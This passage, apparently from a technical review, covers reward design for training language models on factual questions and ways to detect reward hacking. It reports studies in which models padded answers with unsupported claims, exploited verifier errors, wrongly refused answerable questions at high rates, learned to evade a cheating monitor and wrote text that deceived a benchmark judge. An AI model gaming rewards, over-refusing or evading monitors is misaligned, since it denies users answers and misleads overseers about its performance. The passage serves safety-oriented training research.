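GDPO's final step can add to this when many groups are tied. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, with a single reward, this step multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups and M is the number of groups whose rewards vary. If rewards vary in a quarter of the groups, the advantages double. The paper also proposes giving less weight to rewards that the model has already mastered. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead adjusts for correlations between rewards, but doesn't claim that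 this always improves on GDPO.

For short factual questions, the most predictable choice is probably to add the three terms, subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Small differences in length then have only a small effect, and the score for an abstention keeps its intended relation to the scores for other answers. A format requirement may then need a larger weight, or supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

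### What happens when developers add or remove terms

The clearest experiment on refusal is in Rajapakse and de Rijke's *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO to answer from supplied documents, or to refuse if the documents weren't sufficient. A correct refusal earned as much as a correct answer. They also rewarded the model when a ranking model judged its reasoning more relevant to the question than any single document. The table shows averages over four tests, with and without this relevance reward.

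| Measure | Before training | Without relevance reward | With relevance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals, unanswerable questions | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Correct answers, relevant documents only | 43.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Wrong refusals, relevant documents only | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Correct answers, irrelevant documents added | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
| Wrong refusals, irrelevant documents added | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

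The relevance reward reduced wrong refusals by 8 to 11 points and correct refusals by only 4 points, so a term that rewards useful content can partly offset the tendency to refuse. The model still wrongly refused two to three times as often as before training. On StrategyQA, whose questions often require unstated reasoning steps, it refused 86% of the answerable questions when irrelevant documents were present.

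A reward for the form of reasoning also needs a correctness term. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores reasoning by whether its sentences serve as claims, evidence and justification and follow a sensible order. In preliminary runs with only this score, the model's reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. Adding a reward for longer reasoning produced well-structured but factually irrelevant text. Kim and Yang report that adding a correctness reward mitigated both problems, but they give no figures for these runs.

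In the main experiment, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, correctness and length rewards raised accuracy from 74.8% to 77.9%, and adding the structure score raised it to 84.7%. This is good evidence that a third term can help. It doesn't support brevity penalties, though, because the length term rewarded writing more sentences. The length term's own contribution is also unknown, because there was no run with the correctness reward alone.

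A student project seems to point the other way. Pradipta, in *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 school mathematics problems, with five runs for each reward:

| Reward terms | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, format | 48.4% | 287 |
| The same, plus length and repetition | 22.8% | 412 |
| The same, plus length, repetition and step markers | 29.9% | 385 |

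Pradipta concludes that simpler rewards work better, but the number of terms can't be the whole explanation, because the five-term reward did better than the four-term one. The length term is a more likely cause. The thesis calls it a penalty, but its formula rewards both correct and wrong answers more as they approach 500 tokens. Three of the five runs with the four-term reward collapsed, and the models learned to write long text with little content. Pradipta also cut the format weight from 0.2 to 0.05 when adding the other terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one term.

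Liu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding a third reward, for code that runs without errors, to a programming task. Their 7-billion-parameter model already earned rewards for passing tests and for correct programs within the length limit. Averaged over four benchmarks, the new reward reduced the share of faulty programs from 21.0% to 14.2% with GRPO and from 19.6% to 12.8% with GDPO. With GRPO, overlong answers rose from 12.3% to 15.5%. With GDPO they stayed at 12.1%, though the average pass rate fell from 63.4% to 62.0%. Adding a reward can therefore improve the behavior it targets while worsening another, and an overall reward curve could hide this.

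*Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (Pang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that sums a format score of 0 or 1, a recall score from −1.25 to 1.25 and an answer score from −1 to 1. "Recall" here means finding the relevant earlier turns of a conversation, not retrieving facts from the model's weights. Removing the reinforcement learning stage lowered this recall from 92.5% to 85.3% and answer accuracy from 78.9% to 74.1%. The paper doesn't test the terms separately, so the result supports the stage as a whole but not the choice of terms or their ranges.

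### Studies of factual and length rewards together

Few studies vary a factual reward and a length penalty together and report both accuracy and token counts. One of the closest is *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, in which Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide whether documents support a claim. The reward combined correctness, a preference for evidence over intermediate conclusions, and a penalty for reasoning whose length fell outside a target range.

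| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 73.3% |
| All three terms | 75.4% |
| Without the evidence term | 74.3% |
| Without the length term | 64.3% |
| Evidence weight set to 1.0 | 69.6% |
| Length weight set to 0.5 | 69.0% |

Leaving out the length term or choosing the weights badly left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. The length term did more than save tokens, since training without it stopped producing a useful signal. But Bu and colleagues don't give token counts for these runs, so it's unclear how much accuracy would be lost with each reduction in tokens.

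*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports both length and hallucination for a model that answers from supplied material. After reinforcement learning on a rubric reward, the model's reasoning and answers were longer, and it failed about 2% more often on criteria about avoiding hallucination. Adding a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and removed the whole reward at 16,000 made the reasoning traces much shorter, averaging 4,012 tokens, but lowered the CL-bench score from 24.6 to 20.9. That loss is large, given that the penalty starts at about twice the final average length. The experiment doesn't vary a penalty for invented content, so it can't show whether the two penalties reinforce each other.

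The most useful missing experiment on recall without documents would compare four rewards: correctness alone, correctness with a penalty for wrong answers, correctness with a length penalty, and all three terms together. If the length penalty increases abstention much more when wrong answers are also penalized, the terms interact in practice as the break-even calculation predicts.

### A procedure for choosing the weights

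The order of the steps matters because models learn to abstain and shorten their answers faster than they learn to recall facts. Much of this procedure is inferred from the experiments above and from arithmetic, and nobody has tested it as a whole on factual questions.

1. **Choose the normalisation before the weights.** Under GRPO's usual division, runs with different length weights can receive almost the same update in tied groups, so comparing weights would reveal little.

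2. **Train with the factual terms only.** For short questions, this means separate scores for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The developer first measures how often the model's attempts are right and sets the break-even below that share. Starting with correctness alone risks eliminating abstentions for good, as Gao and colleagues found. For long answers, the first stage needs both a precision or truthfulness term and a coverage term.

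3. **Add the length term once recall levels off.** It should apply only to correct answers, preferably centred on their average length, and start with a weight of about 0.1. Rajapakse and de Rijke also staged their reward, raising the correctness weight from 3 to 7 between steps 100 and 800. They didn't compare this schedule with a fixed weight, so its benefit is unknown. *SAW* (2026) suggests timing changes by how much each reward still varies, since one term can stop improving long before another.

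4. **Recalculate the break-even from measured lengths.** For an additive penalty of strength λ, it is

(a − w + λ × (attempt length − abstention length)) / (c − w)

where c, a and w are the scores for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The developer repeats this whenever the average trace length changes substantially.

5. **Replace weights with conditions where a requirement is firm.** In Liu and colleagues' general version of gating, one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold. For long answers, a brevity bonus could count only if at least 90% of the claims are supported and the answer covers at least half of the checklist. *To Answer or to Abstain* uses a softer control. It estimates how many questions in a batch the model should refuse, then adjusts the refusal reward according to the actual rate.

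6. **Compare a small grid of runs.** Two abstention rewards, such as −0.5 and 0, and three length settings (none, loose and strict) give six combinations. Running each with two random seeds makes twelve runs, which a developer can keep affordable by using a smaller model or a few hundred steps. A single seed is risky, given that three of Pradipta's five runs with the same reward collapsed and two did not.

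Each combination in the grid produces a separate model with its own balance of caution and recall. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this point about fixed penalties for wrong answers, and proposes training a model to follow an explicit confidence target instead. That could remove the need to compare wrong-answer penalties, but the developer would still need to compare length settings.

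The total reward can't identify the best run, because a different set of weights changes the scale of the reward. It is better to set limits in advance and then choose the run that uses the fewest tokens within them. Suppose a lookup service requires at least 40% correct answers and at most 15% wrong ones, and the grid produces these results:

| Run | Correct | Wrong | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
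| No length term | 44% | 14% | 600 |
| Loose limit | 43% | 13% | 350 |
| Strict limit | 36% | 8% | 120 |

The loose limit is the best choice here. Under the strict limit, the model uses fewer tokens and makes fewer errors, but it abstains on 56% of questions, compared with 44% under the loose limit. Lowering the abstention reward under the strict limit might recover some of the lost answers, so the developer could try that next. If a forced-answer test shows that the model has become worse at recalling facts, the developer should relax the length limit instead.

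## Detecting reward hacking and deciding when to stop training

The training reward rises both when a model improves and when it is reward hacking, so a developer needs other measurements to tell the two apart. These should use questions that aren't in the training data.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rises while forced-answer accuracy holds | The model is withholding facts it can still recall and may be collapsing into abstention | Mark its forced answers to the questions it declined |
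| Precision rises while win rate falls | The model is padding answers with true but irrelevant facts, or saying very little | Recalculate precision with only the relevant claims, and count the claims |
| Tokens fall while accuracy on hard questions falls | The length penalty is removing reasoning that the model needs for recall | Count responses without reasoning, and repeat the hard questions with a request to reason at length |
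| Training reward rises while an independent judge's score stays flat | The model is exploiting the verifier's errors | Have people check the claims that the verifier has only recently begun to accept |
| Training reward stays at its maximum while other scores stand still | The reward no longer separates good rollouts from bad ones | Count the groups in which every rollout has the same reward |

The first pattern can also be what the developer wants. The PopQA results from Tong Chen and colleagues imply that when the trained Qwen3-8B was forced to answer questions it had declined, only about 5% of its answers were right, so nearly all its abstentions replaced errors. If that percentage had been above the break-even confidence, the model would have been too cautious.

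Accuracy on hard questions should be logged separately, because a large drop there may barely change overall accuracy. If obscure facts make up a tenth of the test and accuracy on them halves from 30% to 15%, overall accuracy drops by only 1.5 points. Reasoning traces are also worth reading, but a reward that penalises shortcuts in the trace can teach the model to hide them.

### Why the total reward can mislead

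In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies. The reward was mainly the sum of three scores between 0 and 1: correctness (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports), detail (the number of claims, up to 15) and quality (a judge's rating). They trained ten models with equal weights and ten with the weight on detail doubled.

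| Score | Before training | Equal weights | Double weight on detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

With the double weight, the number of claims in a typical biography rose from four or five to at least 14, and nearly all the extra claims were unsupported. Yet the total rose from 0.96 to 1.46 even when Wong and colleagues calculated it with equal weights, so a developer who logged only the total would have considered the run a success.

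A reward for format alone can do more damage. In one small test, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on 100 school mathematics problems and rewarded only for putting its answer inside the requested tags. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.0, but accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.060 by step 20 and eventually to 0.025. When correctness made up 70% of the reward and format 30%, both measures improved. These are single runs of a very small model, but they are a good reason to run the first evaluation within the first 20 steps.

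The way a developer measures accuracy can also determine whether training appears to raise or lower it. In the same test-bed, another model's accuracy rose from 0.265 to 0.325 with sampled answers and a simple rule that took the last number as the answer. It fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on 50 questions when the model always chose the most likely token and a judge model identified its answer. Developers should therefore keep the grader and sampling settings the same across checkpoints, and use the sampling settings that users will get.

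### How exploitation of a verifier grows

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's progress came from verifier errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with a rubric for each question and one verifier to mark each criterion. At regular checkpoints, a panel of three stronger judges from different companies marked the same answers.

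The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject. Newly credited criteria are those the training verifier has started to credit since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

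| Measure | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medical | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score, medical run | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

A verifier's error rate before training greatly understates how much reward hacking will follow. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria on the untrained model's answers, but by the end of training 65% of its new credits were wrong. Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so the verifier's mistakes make up a growing share of the apparent progress. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in the medical setting, although Mahmoud and colleagues ran only one seed per configuration.

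The errors fell into three groups. The verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36%), inferred something the answer didn't state (35%), or accepted a related but different point (29%). Splitting a criterion such as "names the capital and the year it was founded" into two should reduce the first kind of error, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

A better verifier can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, so the rubric mostly rewarded coverage and hardly penalized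 invented content.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) found the same weakness in a task where a program can calculate the true score exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to name the features that led an access-control policy to allow or block a request. When the reward measured only recall, with no penalty for naming irrelevant features, the model raised its training reward to 0.974 by listing more features, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. In runs with a similar reward that also ignored padding, the word count stayed normal, so a length check would have missed the problem. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

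The pattern in the last row of the opening table also occurred in these experiments. Almost every rollout stated the right decision, so a reward for the decision alone reached its maximum within a few steps. After that, rollouts in the same group received equal rewards, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict the type of failure before training by giving each verifier pairs of answers of known quality. The verifier that checked only the decision preferred the worse answer 50% of the time, and the recall-only verifier did so 13% of the time. The test didn't reliably predict how large the damage would be. To test a verifier for factual answers, a developer could take 60 correct answers and make altered copies, some with a false claim added, some with irrelevant facts added and some with a key fact removed. If the verifier often scores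 the copies with irrelevant facts as highly as the originals, training will probably produce padded answers.

### The citation experiment

Even a verifier with almost no false positives can leave room for hacking. In a Stanford student project, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite medical papers that exist. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases, and the reward was

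(real − 2 × invented) / all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

An answer with no references scored −1. On 40 test questions with four answers each, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 steps. The number of references per answer barely changed, from 7.2 to 7.7, so the model hadn't raised its score by citing less. Goyal also looked for repeated references and for citations packed into single sentences, and found no sign that either explained the gain.

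Training beyond step 750 didn't help. The share of invented references rose again, to 79.7% by step 1,479, though the rise is small enough to be chance. A 3-billion-parameter model also peaked at step 750. Keeping the learning rate constant after that step made no difference, so a shrinking learning rate doesn't explain the plateau. Goyal thinks the most likely cause is gradual drift away from the original model but didn't test this. Goyal also picked the best of seven checkpoints using the same 40 questions that measured the gain, so the 8.8-point improvement is probably slightly overstated.

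The verifier checked only that a cited paper existed. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited better-known papers about anxiety and epilepsy, whereas the original model had cited a study on the right subject.

The reward also has a loophole that the model didn't exploit. An answer with no references scores −1. Ignoring the small sentence penalty, an answer in which a share v of the references are real scores 3v − 2, which is below −1 when less than a third are real. The trained model averaged −1.31, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing. Goyal set the −1 score to prevent this, but it was too high for a model that invents most of its references. Before training, a developer should calculate the scores for an empty answer, an abstention and a one-line answer, and compare them with the model's current average.

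### A different judge for evaluation

Using a separate judge for evaluation is the easiest safeguard, and it catches errors that only the training judge makes. This fails when the judges share a weakness. In a coding task, Wong and colleagues penalised cheating that a judge model detected, and the policy learned to evade detection. That judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

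In a more extreme case, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that reasons before it scores (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). The model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Arena-Hard benchmark by writing text that deceived the benchmark's judge.

General chat benchmarks can miss hacking for the same reason. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge's score. A model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 to 8.5. For factual training, the independent check should therefore include reference answers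 or retrieved evidence, with people marking a sample.

### Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts

A developer can also run a monitor during training and either penalise the rollouts it flags or leave them out of the update. In the biography task, using an ordinary judge this way had no effect, and correctness ended at 0.09. A stronger judge with a lower threshold for flagging, combined with easier prompts, suppressed the hacking and raised correctness to 0.32. Correcting the reward by using equal weights worked better, with correctness reaching 0.49 without a monitor.

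When the monitor in the coding task was a judge model, discarding flagged rollouts worked no better than penalising them. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating but also strengthened the incentive to evade the monitor. The type of monitor error mattered as well as the amount. Simulated monitors with random errors and only 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. Wong and colleagues found no method that removed the hacking completely without reducing performance.

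*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports better results for penalties, which cut hacking below 20% and preserved performance on the real task. However, its remedies relied on some access to the true reward or to labels showing which rollouts were hacks, and developers rarely have either for long factual answers. Guerreiro (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, has a language model read rollouts during training and write new penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. This allowed longer training and improved results on outside benchmarks in counselling and creative writing. The method can still penalise only what that model detects, and an invented date is harder to detect than a strange style.

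### A stronger KL penalty

Evidence conflicts on whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking. Tong Chen and colleagues found that a higher KL coefficient stopped their model from collapsing into very short answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty also prevented the worst of the hacking when a 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored school mathematics. But Liu, Yu and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, and none stopped the hacking.

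These results could all be right, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this argument and describes KL control as a last resort that limits the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the reward itself. Even a strong penalty may permit an exploit that is close to what the model already does, such as adding one more plausible date, and it also limits useful changes.

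### When to stop

Tong Chen and colleagues stop training when the score on any general test drops by more than 10%. This rule is simple and protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure, but it can't detect a loss that none of the tests measures, and it takes effect only after scores have dropped. Their comparison model trained on VeriScore still finished 23% below its starting AlpacaEval win rate, so a developer should also return to an earlier checkpoint after stopping.

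The threshold also has to suit the size of the test. If a model gets 20% of 500 obscure questions right, a 10% relative drop is 2 points, barely more than the standard error of one measurement. *EvalStop* (2026) instead stops training after several consecutive declines in the evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. If the score is only fluctuating at random, any three consecutive evaluations have a one-in-six chance of showing two declines, and any four have a one-in-24 chance of showing three. Requiring three declines rather than two therefore gives fewer false alarms but delays the stop. The published tests of this rule used synthetic training curves, so its value in real runs is unproven.

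Mahmoud and colleagues offer a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and then measure how much less probable those answers become without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The signal can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because the gap measures only how closely the model follows the rubric.

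The right time to stop training varies too much to set in advance. In experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of their eight settings and never appeared in the other two. An AI agent that compared early and late rollouts estimated the onset to within 20 steps on average, whereas two monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six cases. A developer can make the same comparison by hand, reading the highest-scoring rollouts from the start of training next to the latest ones.

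For a factual model, the developer can also use the limits set for choosing between runs to decide when to stop training, if they cover wrong answers, forced-answer accuracy, coverage and win rate. The developer saves every checkpoint and stops training when the model breaks the same limit in two evaluations in a row. They then pick the best checkpoint that met all the limits and measure its final scores on questions that weren't used to choose it.
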